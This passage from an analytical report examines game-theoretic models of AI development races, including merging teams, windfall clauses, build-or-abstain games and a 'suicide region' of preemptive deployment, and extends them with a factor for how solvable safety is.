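Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to make the race safer. Teams could merge, which reduces n. They could build trust, share technology or agree on common aims, which reduces e. Funders could favor kinds of AI research in which risk-taking brings little advantage, which raises µ. Teams could also keep their capabilities secret, or agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium.

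With no information and e = µ = 1, merging five teams into two cuts the risk from 0.80 to 0.50. Halving the enmity between those two teams then reduces the risk to zero, because µ/(en) rises to 1.

Merging teams does not always reduce the risk. If teams know only their own capability and µ is high, a weak team that skimped on safety is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Armstrong and colleagues did not recommend splitting teams up, which they thought would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams somehow forgot what they knew about each other.

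Secrecy can also make agreements harder to reach. The EA Forum wiki entry *AI race* reports a further worry from the journal version, that teams may become secretive and trust each other less if people learn that ignorance is safer.

Bova and colleagues analyzed the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, as a way to reduce enmity. Before the race ends, every firm promises to donate a share, τ, of any enormous profits from AI if it wins. How much this helps depends on d, how bad a firm considers a donation to the causes that would receive the money, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause has the same effect on precautions as reducing enmity from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). If firms pledge half their winnings and d = 0.4, for example, an enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.31. If they pledge everything, it falls to 0 and every firm takes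 full precautions.

In the model, firms often gain from such a pledge. Bova and colleagues considered two firms with e = 0.5 and µ = 2 that will know each other's capabilities during the race. Without the clause, the risk of disaster is 0.23 and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledge everything, there is no risk and each gets 1 − d whoever wins, so both gain if d is below about 0.42. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had signed, so no firm would have to give up its profits alone.

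All these remedies work by persuading teams to raise s, which can remove the danger only because s = 1 means total safety in this model. Teams also cannot decline to build, though some other models allow this. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models countries' strategic decisions about when to use risky technologies. In that model, a country that is behind waits until it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or the country is not very capable.

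According to the abstract of the 2016 version, the results point towards safer AI development only if they persist in more realistic models. One way to test whether they do is to weaken the precautions and keep everything else the same.

### Solving the model again with less effective precautions

The following calculation uses Armstrong and colleagues' definitions but is not in their paper. If we include the solvability factor q, the winner's expected payoff becomes qs and every other team's (1 − e)qs.

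When no team knows its capability, a small cut in precautions now gains a team εeqs/µ and costs it εq/n. Both are q times what they were before, so q cancels out and the equilibrium is still s = µ/(en). The risk, however, is now

1 − qs = 1 − qµ/(en).

The same is true of the other two cases. Every payoff is multiplied by q, and multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number does not change which choice is best. Bova and colleagues use this principle for part of the windfall clause, which reduces the value of success by the same factor for winners and losers. The principle also applies to Emery-Xu and colleagues' main model, because luck affects who wins but every payoff depends on a system succeeding.

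So teams that expect their best precautions to work one time in a thousand behave the same as teams that expect them to work every time. Whatever q is, two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 choose s = 0.5 if neither knows its own capability, and each cares just as much about beating the other. But each team's expected payoff is only 0.0125 when q is 0.05, compared with 0.25 when q is 1. Most people would want to stay out of such a race, but the model cannot represent that.

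If q is exactly 0, every team gets 0 whatever anyone does. No team can gain by changing its precautions, so every combination of choices is an equilibrium. The model then predicts certain disaster if someone builds, but it doesn't predict whether the teams will take every precaution, none, or something in between.

Uncertainty about q makes no difference either, as long as its average value stays the same. A team that gives its precautions a 10% chance of working perfectly and a 90% chance of being useless has the same expected payoffs as one that is sure q is 0.1. Payoffs like these already measure how much a team values each outcome, so they don't support Emery-Xu and colleagues' suggestion that uncertainty about safety research would lead a risk-averse country to spend less on it. That suggestion may be true in a richer model.

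### The remedies when q is low

Since behavior does not depend on q, the remedies still raise precautions by as much as before, but those precautions reduce the risk by less. If a remedy reduces the risk by 0.30 when precautions work, it reduces the risk by 0.30 × q when they may not.

These figures apply the formulas with µ = 1 except where the table says otherwise. The last column is worked here.

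| Remedy | Change in risk if q = 1 | Change in risk if q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Merge five teams into two (e = 1, no information) | 0.80 → 0.50 | 0.99 → 0.975 |
| Halve enmity from 1 to 0.5 (two teams, no information) | 0.50 → 0 | 0.975 → 0.95 |
| Raise µ from 1 to 2 (two teams, e = 1, no information) | 0.50 → 0 | 0.975 → 0.95 |
| Replace public information with none (two teams, e = 1) | 0.67 → 0.50 | 0.983 → 0.975 |

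With q at 0.05, no remedy of this kind can bring the risk below 0.95. Merging five teams into two lowers the risk by 30 percentage points when precautions work, but by only 1.5 points when q is 0.05.

Someone who is certain that AI will be built could still argue for these remedies. The merger raises the chance of success from 1% to 2.5%, proportionally the same improvement as from 20% to 50%. If there is no alternative to racing, a small increase in the chance of survival could justify a great deal of effort. But 97.5% of such races would still end in disaster, so the argument depends heavily on there being no alternative.

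The windfall clause gives a similar result, which is also calculated here. In Bova and colleagues' example, a full pledge gives each firm q(1 − d), compared with about 0.58q without a pledge. The q cancels again, so firms are exactly as willing to sign as before. At q = 0.05, they would all sign and take full precautions, and the risk would fall from about 0.961 to 0.95.

This also limits one of Bova and colleagues' more encouraging findings, that firms have more reason to sign when the competition is more dangerous. The danger they measured comes from competition, such as extra rivals or greater enmity, and a windfall clause can remove it. Signing does not reduce danger that comes from a low q, so that danger gives firms no further reason to sign.

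Research that raises q works differently, because it reduces the risk even if teams take no more precautions than before. If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 know neither their own capability nor each other's, raising q from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 0.975 to 0.75. Research and precautions also make each other more effective, because the chance of success is q × s. With q at 0.5, persuading both teams to take full precautions would remove another 25 percentage points of risk, compared with only 2.5 at q = 0.05.

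### When precautions also cost money

The result that behavior does not depend on q holds only if every payoff shrinks along with q. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the only downside of precautions is lost speed, which matters less as the prize loses value. Real precautions also cost money, which a team has to spend whether or not its system succeeds.

This can be added to the model in the no-information case, again as an extension worked here. Let a team that chooses s pay fs, where f is the price of full precautions on the same scale as the other payoffs. Cutting precautions by ε now also saves the team εf. The equilibrium becomes

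s = (µ/e)(1/n − f/q),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If it is negative, teams take no precautions at all.

With two teams again, e = 1, µ = 1 and a price of f = 0.05, the teams choose s = 0.45 at q = 1, slightly less than the 0.5 they would choose if precautions were free. They choose s = 0.25 at q = 0.2 and s = 0 at q = 0.1. Their chance of success at these three values of q is 45%, 5% and 0, compared with 50%, 10% and 5% if precautions were free.

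When precautions are weak, teams may thus also stop paying for them. A subsidy that covered the price would bring both teams back to s = 0.5. At q = 0.1, this would raise their chance of success from zero to only 5%.

Any price above zero also means that teams take no precautions when q is 0, since they would be paying for something useless.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) depart further from the original model. In both, safety improves at a given rate over time, so the main choice is when or how fast to build rather than how much safety to buy.

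### When precautions have a ceiling

A low q makes every precaution less effective, including the basic ones. Alternatively, basic precautions might work as well as ever, but extra effort beyond a certain point might add nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues raise a similar possibility in a note about biological research. They write that even very strict safety measures might not remove all the risk, and cite a study of high-security laboratories that found about one accidental infection for every 100 person-years of full-time work. In their model, however, countries can achieve complete safety.

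An extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, also worked out here, adds the ceiling by letting the chance of success equal s up to some level, k, and stay at k for any higher s. No team chooses an s above k, since that would slow it down without making its system safer. Below k, cutting precautions has the same benefits and drawbacks as in the original model. So when no team knows its capability, each chooses the lower of µ/(en) and k.

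The table shows the risk with e = 1 and µ = 1, and adds the case of a low q for comparison.

| | Five teams | Three teams | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Ceiling at 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ceiling at 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| No ceiling, q = 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.975 |

With the ceiling at 0.3, merging five teams into three still helps, because five teams stop short of the ceiling. Merging three into two has no effect, because three teams already reach it. With the ceiling at 0.05, even twenty teams would take all the precautions that work, so merging teams, lowering enmity or agreeing to be more careful would make no difference.

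In the last two rows, the best achievable chance of success is 5%. When q is 0.05, a team must give up a full point of speed to reach it, and competition stops teams from doing so. Under the ceiling, a team gives up only 0.05 points of speed to reach the same 5%, so every team does, and the extreme danger that remains is not due to competition.

The ceiling has a slightly weaker effect when teams know one another's capabilities, because a leader with a very close rival will still choose a safety level below it. With public information and a ceiling of 0.05, merging five teams into two reduces the risk from about 0.956 to 0.952.

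Somebody who believes that safety is nearly out of reach could have either of two situations in mind, and competition affects them differently. If the only hope is a method that takes a lot of effort and probably won't work, racing makes a bad situation worse, because teams won't make the full effort. If the only precautions available are a few that take little effort, teams will probably adopt them even in a fierce race.

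Research could also move a race from the situation where the ceiling limits safety to the one where competition does. Suppose research raises the ceiling from 0.05 to 0.3 in a race between two teams. Both teams raise their safety to the new ceiling, and the risk falls from 0.95 to 0.70. If research then raises the ceiling to 0.8, the teams stop at 0.5 because competition now limits their safety. Reducing enmity would then help again, and could lower the risk from 0.50 to 0.20.

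## Adding the option not to build

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot stay out of the race, so a low chance of success does not change how they behave. If developers can decline to build, they can compare building with keeping the present world, and the chance of success determines which game they are playing.

### The build-or-abstain game

Suppose two developers decide at the same time whether to build or abstain. The first finished system succeeds with probability p, regardless of who builds it or how much they spend on precautions. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. Both know p, an assumption that a later section relaxes.

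The payoffs use Armstrong and colleagues' scale, which runs from 0 for a disaster to 1 for a developer's own success. If nobody builds, each developer gets the status quo value, a. The game is this report's own extension of their paper. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | a, a | p(1 − e), p |
| **A builds** | p, p(1 − e) | p(1 − e/2), p(1 − e/2) |

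If A builds alone, its expected payoff is p. B gets 1 − e if A's system succeeds, so B's expected payoff is p(1 − e). If both build, each is equally likely to win or lose, so each one's expected payoff is the average of p and p(1 − e), which is p(1 − e/2).

A disaster leaves both developers with 0, whoever caused it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats this as the main difference between uncontrolled AI and an ordinary weapon. A missile or nuclear warhead mainly harms the enemy and endangers its owner only through the enemy's response, while an AI system that escapes control threatens its developer directly.

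If B abstains, A gets p by building and a by abstaining, so it should build only if p is greater than a. If B builds, A gets p(1 − e/2) by building and p(1 − e) by abstaining. Building is then better by pe/2, which is positive as long as the technology has some chance of working (p > 0) and A minds losing (e > 0). Under those conditions, A does better to build if B is certain to build, however dangerous the technology is.

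### Where the prisoner's dilemma ends

The table shows the payoffs for two values of p when a = 0.5 and e = 1.

| | p = 0.7 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| One builds | 0.70 for the builder, 0 for the other | 0.30 for the builder, 0 for the other |
| Both build | 0.35 each | 0.15 each |

At p = 0.7, each developer does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get 0.35 each, although each would get 0.50 if neither built. With these values of a and e, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for every p between 0.5 and 1.

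At p = 0.3, a developer whose rival abstains gets 0.50 by abstaining too and only 0.30 by building. If the rival builds, the developer does better by building too. Each developer therefore does best by matching the other, which makes this an assurance game. The same holds for every p above 0 and below 0.5.

In general, the game changes at p = a. Above that point, it is a prisoner's dilemma only if both developers prefer the status quo to a race, which requires p to be below a/(1 − e/2). If enmity is only 0.5 and a is still 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only for p between 0.5 and 0.67. At p = 0.8, each developer expects 0.60 from a race and 0.50 from the status quo. Both would therefore refuse an offer of mutual restraint, a situation game theorists call a deadlock.

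In this game, an agreement not to build is easier to keep when safety is out of reach. A developer that puts p at 0.7 gains 0.20 by secretly breaking the agreement, while one that puts p at 0.3 loses 0.20. The more pessimistic developer therefore has no reason to cheat unless it thinks its rival is cheating.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on LessWrong in August 2026, reaches the same cutoff on a different scale. It sets the value of the status quo at 0, makes winning as good as losing is bad, and treats the winner losing control of its system as a disaster for both sides. It assumes that the sides are equally likely to win and that the first superintelligence can stop or defeat any later one. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster is below the cutoff and a stag hunt when it is above. The cutoff is a 10% risk if disaster is nine times as bad as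 winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The post was a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that AI allows nothing like nuclear deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, but people worried about AI think that building a superintelligence is the same as "firing" it. If a rival secretly builds an aligned system, it is too late to retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the risk of disaster is well above 50%. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the cutoff is that high only for someone who considers disaster no worse than winning is good. The cutoff also does not depend on how bad it is to lose. The same is true in the build-or-abstain game, where enmity does not affect whether p is above or below a.

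### If winning is worth more than disaster costs

A reader of the post objected that the benefit of winning could equal or exceed the harm of disaster. Disaster kills everyone, but the winner might gain the resources of the reachable universe to use as it sees fit. The reader added that a leader who expects to die of old age might see superintelligence as a chance to live almost forever.

This objection lowers a, because the status quo is worth less compared with such a large prize. If disaster is x times as bad as winning is good, then a = x/(1 + x), and a developer should refrain from building alone only if the risk of disaster is above 1/(1 + x). The last two rows extend the post's cutoff to cases where winning matters more.

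| Disaster compared with winning | Status quo value, a | Risk above which building alone is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times as bad as winning is good | 0.99 | 1% |
| 9 times as bad | 0.90 | 10% |
| Equally bad | 0.50 | 50% |
| One-third as bad | 0.25 | 75% |
| One-ninth as bad | 0.10 | 90% |

So a leader who wants the prize nine times as much as he fears disaster should build alone even if the risk is 85%. The post's author replied that government leaders do not take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might well do so. The objector expected leaders to start considering life extension around when they start taking extinction seriously, because both follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

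The objection is strongest for moderate risks. If p is 0.01, a developer should build alone only if winning is more than 99 times as good as disaster is bad. If p is 0, no prize is large enough. The objection also assumes that abstaining now means giving up the prize. Someone who expects a safer chance to build later would value the status quo more, because it includes that chance.

### Other routes to an assurance game

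Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end with an assurance game, but the danger of racing is not enough to produce it. Their game was still a prisoner's dilemma after they cut the payoff from a mutual race, so they also lowered the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. Its lead may be too small, and rivals can steal its system or sabotage the data centers that run it. Finally, they raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

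Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not lower the payoff from racing alone to reflect the danger, because they were arguing that a race makes AI more dangerous. If the danger comes from the technology itself, a lone developer faces it too. A low p then produces an assurance game even if the winner dominates the world and cooperation brings no extra benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is more useful to someone who thinks a careful lone developer would probably succeed. They also list dangers that alignment would not remove, such as misuse of an aligned system or a war to prevent a rival from finishing one. These lower p even for a developer that has solved the alignment problem.

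Companies and countries are rushing to build AI, but this does not show that p is above the cutoff. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess does not make it a chess tournament, and anyone who wants a prize is making a mistake. Her title refers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

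The distinction matters because people cite the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Grace points out that both arguments hold only if the incentives reward speed. But an observer cannot infer the incentives from whether a rival holds back. In an assurance game, a developer that fully understands the danger may still build because it does not trust its rival to refrain.

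### How much trust abstaining requires

Suppose A thinks there is a probability t that B will abstain. If B does abstain, A is better off by a − p for having abstained too. If B builds, A is worse off by pe/2. Abstaining is the better choice if t(a − p) is greater than (1 − t)pe/2, which means that

t > (pe/2)/(a − p + pe/2).

The table gives this minimum confidence in the rival for a = 0.5.

| Chance of success, p | Confidence needed if e = 1 | Confidence needed if e = 0.5 |
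|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 82% | 69% |
| 0.40 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 43% | 27% |
| 0.20 | 25% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% |

At p = 0.40 and e = 1, a developer should abstain only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too, the same threshold the hunters face in Rousseau's story. At p = 0.10, it should abstain if it gives its rival more than an 11% chance of abstaining, even if it thinks the rival will probably build. Abstaining gives up only a slight chance of a good outcome and may preserve a world worth 0.5.

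In a 2023 article for Time, Grace compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by walking carefully. But one person considers sprinting because he thinks Bob might sprint, and that he can do it more carefully than Bob. The thinner the ice, the more certain he would have to be that Bob will sprint before sprinting himself made sense.

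Fear of losing does not change the cutoff, but it raises how confident a developer must be that the other will abstain before it should abstain too. In the LessWrong post's example, where disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a = 0.9 and e = 0.2. If the risk of disaster is 20%, each side should abstain if it is more than 44% confident that the other will. If losing were as bad as disaster (e = 1), the figure would be 80%. Ash's worry therefore cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make mutual abstention much harder to achieve.

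In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to an international race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accepted two assumptions that people use to argue for racing: that the first country to build a superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put their survival first. They argued that if these assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

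A decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a sudden leap would leave little time to learn how to control the system. A rival that saw the leap coming might attack the data centers or chip factories involved, which could start a war between great powers. Even a controlled superintelligence might end democracy at home by giving too much power to the few people in charge of it.

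In the build-or-abstain game, the assumption that raises e therefore also lowers p. As an invented example, suppose that a = 0.5 and that gradual progress would give e = 0.5 and p = 0.7. A race would then be worth 0.525 to each country, and both would prefer it to restraint. If a sudden leap gave e = 1 and p = 0.3, they would be in an assurance game, where each would abstain only if it was at least 43% confident that the other would too. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so their argument establishes the direction of the change but not its size.

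They also argue that states need less confidence in each other as the difference in value between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so an agreement could work even if checks on it were far from perfect. The formula partly supports this. Its denominator is that difference, and its numerator is what a developer loses by abstaining when its rival builds. When p falls, the difference widens and the loss shrinks, and both changes reduce the trust a developer needs.

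Greater enmity also widens the difference, but it raises the possible loss by a larger proportion. At p = 0.3, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the difference from 0.275 to 0.35 but also raises the confidence needed from 27% to 43%. The wide gap that Katzke and Futerman describe therefore makes cooperation easier only if it comes mainly from the danger of the technology rather than the horror of losing.

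One of the paper's examples shows how much trust a country might need when its chances of success are good. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and is 90% sure that it can control it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It builds because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk. On the payoff scale used here, the United States values the status quo as highly as its own success, so a = 1. Since it is sure to finish first, it would hold back only if it were at least 90% confident that China would not build, and it is only 80% confident.

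A developer that is ahead generally needs more trust in its rival than one that is behind, because it gives up a better chance of winning. If A has a probability w of finishing first when both build, the formula contains pew in place of pe/2. With p = 0.3, a = 0.5 and e = 1, a leader with w = 0.9 must be 57% confident that its rival will hold back, while the rival needs to be only 13% confident that the leader will. The developer that is behind may therefore find it easier to hold back first.

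### When success is almost impossible

If *p* is exactly 0, anyone who builds causes a disaster, so a developer that builds always gets 0. A developer that abstains gets a payoff of *a* if its rival also abstains and 0 if its rival builds. Abstaining is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than building and sometimes better.

It is still a Nash equilibrium for both developers to build, because neither can save itself by stopping alone. Another reader of the LessWrong post described this game and suggested calling it "Doomsday". The post's author replied that the game arises only if disaster is certain, since any chance of success gives a developer some reason to build when the other does.

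This indifference disappears if building uses resources. Let k be the value of the money, staff and computing power that building requires, measured on the same scale as the other payoffs. If the rival abstains, building is worth p − k, so abstaining is better when p is below a + k. If the rival builds, joining the race gains pe/2 but uses up k, so abstaining is better when p is below 2k/e. When p is below both thresholds, abstaining is better whatever the rival does, so it is strictly dominant. With a = 0.5, e = 1 and k = 0.05, this happens when p is below 0.1.

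Those values of a, e and k are what Grace's arms race with a 50% chance of destruction gives when its payoffs are converted to a scale from 0 to 1. She noted that her game would become an ordinary arms race if the risk were very low, and that nobody would want to build if it were very high. The formulas show where these changes occur with her numbers:

- Below a 45% risk of disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
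- Between 45% and 90%, it is an assurance game.
- Above 90%, abstaining is strictly dominant.

At Grace's figure of 50%, the game is barely an assurance game, and each side should abstain only if it is more than 80% confident that the other will too. Mutual restraint can therefore be stable in her example, but reaching it would take a lot of trust.

She also pointed out that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. With a smaller cost, abstaining is strictly dominant much less often. If k is 0.001 and e is 1, it is strictly dominant only when p is below 0.002. The cost of development will therefore keep a developer out of a race only if the developer is almost certain of disaster or cares little about who wins.

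Grace recounts a conversation in which her friends argue for racing. They think it is worth trying to win if there is still a small chance of success, their own side would use a victory a bit better, and the others are going to build anyway. Leaving aside the cost, they are right that racing is the best response in this game to a rival that is certain to build. But their argument treats the rival's decision as fixed, and in an assurance game that decision may depend on what the rival expects them to do.

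Grace replied with her argument for unilateral safety work, which fails if no such work can succeed. She also argued that people with superhuman AI would probably create similarly good futures whichever country they came from. This second argument amounts to lowering e, and it still works when safety is out of reach. With k = 0.001 and e = 0.1, abstaining is strictly dominant at any p below 0.02, a range ten times as wide as when e is 1. Her friends doubted that the other side's values would turn out as good. The next section discusses *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which examines how a rival can push a developer to act even when both expect disaster.

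### When every finished system has to be safe

The analysis so far considers only the first system built. But the loser of a race might still finish its own system, which might cause a disaster even if the winner's did not. Roussel and colleagues list this as a possibility their model leaves out.

Suppose that both systems have to be safe and that each succeeds or fails independently of the other. If both developers build, the chance of avoiding disaster is p × p = p², and each developer's expected payoff falls to p²(1 − e/2). If only one builds, nothing changes. A developer facing a builder should now abstain when p(1 − e) is greater than p²(1 − e/2), which simplifies to

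p < (1 − e)/(1 − e/2).

At e = 0.5, this cutoff is 2/3. With p = 0.4, a developer whose rival races gets 0.20 by abstaining and 0.12 by racing. If a is 0.5, it should also abstain when its rival abstains, so abstaining is strictly dominant and neither side needs to trust the other. The LessWrong post's author similarly commented that if the loser's misaligned AI can also cause disaster, mutual restraint can be the only equilibrium over a range of high risks.

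At p = 0.6, however, a developer would rather build if its rival abstains (0.60 against 0.50) and abstain if its rival builds (0.30 against 0.27). This is the game of chicken, named after the contest where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each developer has a reason to commit early to building, because its rival then does better by abstaining. A developer could therefore prefer threatening to build over promising to abstain.

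The cutoff depends heavily on enmity. It is 0.89 if e = 0.2 and 0.18 if e = 0.9. If e = 1, it falls to 0, because a developer that regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster loses nothing by adding to the danger. The United States holds this view in Katzke and Futerman's example. They contrast it with the view of the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the possibility that an atomic test might destroy the atmosphere and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise suggest that extinction may be substantially worse than domination by a rival. Anyone who agrees has an e below 1, though how far below is a matter of judgment.

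The assumption that failures are independent also matters. If both developers use the same method and its success depends on a fact about AI that neither can change, their systems will tend to be safe or unsafe together, so a second system adds little danger. With e = 0.5, a developer should stay out of its rival's race if a second system has less than a 2/3 chance of being safe given that the first is safe. That chance is p when failures are independent, but with a shared method it could be close to 1 even if p is tiny, in which case the original assurance game returns.

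So why p is low affects the result. If each project is likely to make its own fatal mistake, every extra project adds danger, and a developer may have good reason to abstain even if its rival builds. If nobody has a method that works, the first project is already likely to end in disaster, and a second adds little danger.

### Models in which somebody always builds

Other models let countries slow down but do not let them prevent AI from being built. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), describes a one-round game in which two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated strategy. The accelerated strategy gives less priority to reducing risk and leads to a more dangerous kind of AI. Whatever they choose, exactly one country develops artificial general intelligence, which RAND defines as AI that can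 replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. That country gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later.

They found that countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks. If the risks are larger, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Cooperation here means that both countries develop AI at the baseline pace, so its value comes from the safer system they get. If efforts to reduce risk had no effect, AI would be equally dangerous at either pace. A country would then gain by accelerating whenever this improved its chance of being first, without giving up any safety.

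Abraham and colleagues hope their model will help policymakers distinguish risks inherent in the technology from those that international cooperation could solve. That is the right distinction when safety cannot be bought, but their model assumes that AI will arrive, so it cannot be used to study how to avoid the first kind of risk. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), comes closer to addressing this. Root adds cumulative existential risks to a series of race games and suggests that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

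Roussel and colleagues come closest to modeling a moratorium. In their model, two countries either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause and become completely safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be more than 1. The countries may differ in capability, and a parameter σ measures the uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. A higher σ makes the outcome of the race depend less on who is ahead.

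These values determine which of four strategic "worlds" the countries are in. The ranges in the table come from the formulas in the paper's appendix, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. In the last column, the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, so it wins 88% of the time if both countries make the same choice.

| World | Equilibrium | Countries level | One country ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
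| Trust | Both race or both pause | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

When the countries are level, each prefers to pause if its rival pauses and C exceeds 1.6. If its rival races, it prefers to pause only if C exceeds 8.9. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting safety then does less to improve a country's chance of winning.

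In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frontrunner is more willing to pause, whereas in the build-or-abstain game a leader needs more trust than its rival does to abstain. The results differ because a country that pauses for safety can still win, and probably will if its lead is large enough, while a developer that abstains gives up any chance of winning.

Even when both countries pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, and it is safe only because the model assumes that pausing works. To test this assumption, this report extends the paper's payoff formula with the solvability factor, so that a pause succeeds with probability q and racing with probability 0.85q. A country's expected payoff becomes −C plus q times an amount that does not depend on q. The comparison between racing and pausing is therefore the same for every q above 0, and the thresholds in the table do not change.

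If two equally capable countries put the harm of catastrophe at C = 10, both will pause whether q is 1 or 0.05. The pause leads to a safe superintelligence at q = 1 but to catastrophe 95% of the time at q = 0.05, and neither country can choose never to build.

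## Why rivals may still deploy when they expect disaster

In the build-or-abstain game, two developers who both expect a disaster can hold back if each trusts the other enough. But *The Suicide Region* (Tan 2025, revised May 2026, also titled *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*) argues that rational countries will deploy a system they expect to do more harm than good, and that a worse disaster would not deter them.

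### Leading and following

Tan starts by asking why the United States and China are speeding up their work on AI when both acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe. In finance, real options theory studies investments that a firm can make now or later. It usually recommends waiting when the outcome is very uncertain, because the firm may learn that the investment is a mistake. Waiting can make sense even in a race. Tan cites the economist Helen Weeds, who found that rivals for a patent may both hold off at first.

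In Tan's model, two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower. The prize, V, is the economic value of a working system, which changes randomly over time. The leader pays a cost, I, that it cannot recover. If the system works, the follower gets a share S of the prize and the leader gets the rest. If it fails, each country loses D.

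The chance of success, p (π in the paper), depends on how long researchers have worked on safety before deployment. Tan sets p = 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the research time and λ is the rate of learning. With λ at 0.1 per year, p is 0.39 after five years and 0.63 after ten. In this model, neither country can raise λ by spending more, so money cannot shorten the time that safety research takes.

The expected payoffs are:

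- **Leader:** (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- **Follower:** SpV − (1 − p)D

A follower that stayed out of the race suffers as much from a disaster as the leader that caused it, so the expected harm, (1 − p)D, is the same for both.

### The suicide region

A country would rather lead than follow if the leader's payoff is higher. The disaster term cancels when we compare the two, which leaves (1 − 2S)pV > I. Leading is therefore better when the prize is above the preemption threshold,

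I/((1 − 2S)p),

as long as S is less than one half. Preemption means acting early only because a rival would otherwise act first.

For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, the leader's payoff must be above zero. This requires a prize above the survival threshold,

(I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p).

Tan calls the space between the two thresholds the suicide region. In this region, a country expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more by letting its rival deploy. The table shows the thresholds when I = 1, S = 0 and D = 10.

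| Chance of success, p | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Width of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,090 | 990 |

The width is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. The revised paper subtracts them in the opposite order, which gives a negative number. If D rises from 10 to 1,000 at p = 0.5, the survival threshold rises from 12 to 1,002, but the preemption threshold stays at 2.

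In Tan's model, a country ignores the size of the disaster but responds to its chance of success, p. A lower p raises the preemption threshold, because a country gains less from beating its rival to a prize it is less likely to collect. At p = 0, neither threshold is finite and nobody deploys, however large the prize.

The chance of success, p, may have to be extremely small before it stops anyone. Tan mentions estimates that put the economic impact of AGI in the quadrillions of dollars, and a planned supercomputer project costing $100 billion. If the prize is $1 quadrillion, the cost is $100 billion and the winner takes everything, a country does better to lead than to follow whenever p is above 0.01%.

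*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) derives the condition for the region to exist, D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − p)), where D is the loss from a disaster. With I = 1, S = 0.1 and p = 0.5, any loss above 0.25 is enough. If the winner takes everything, any possible disaster is enough. Tan's original condition also includes the prize V, which determines whether a country is inside the region but not whether the region exists.

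In Tan's model, enough research eventually closes the region, because both thresholds approach I as p approaches 1 with S = 0. This result changes with the solvability factor q, an extension added in this report. Suppose that p can never exceed 0.05, however long researchers work. With the same costs as in the table, the preemption threshold never falls below 20 and the survival threshold never falls below 210. Any prize between 20 and 210 will eventually be inside the region and stay there.

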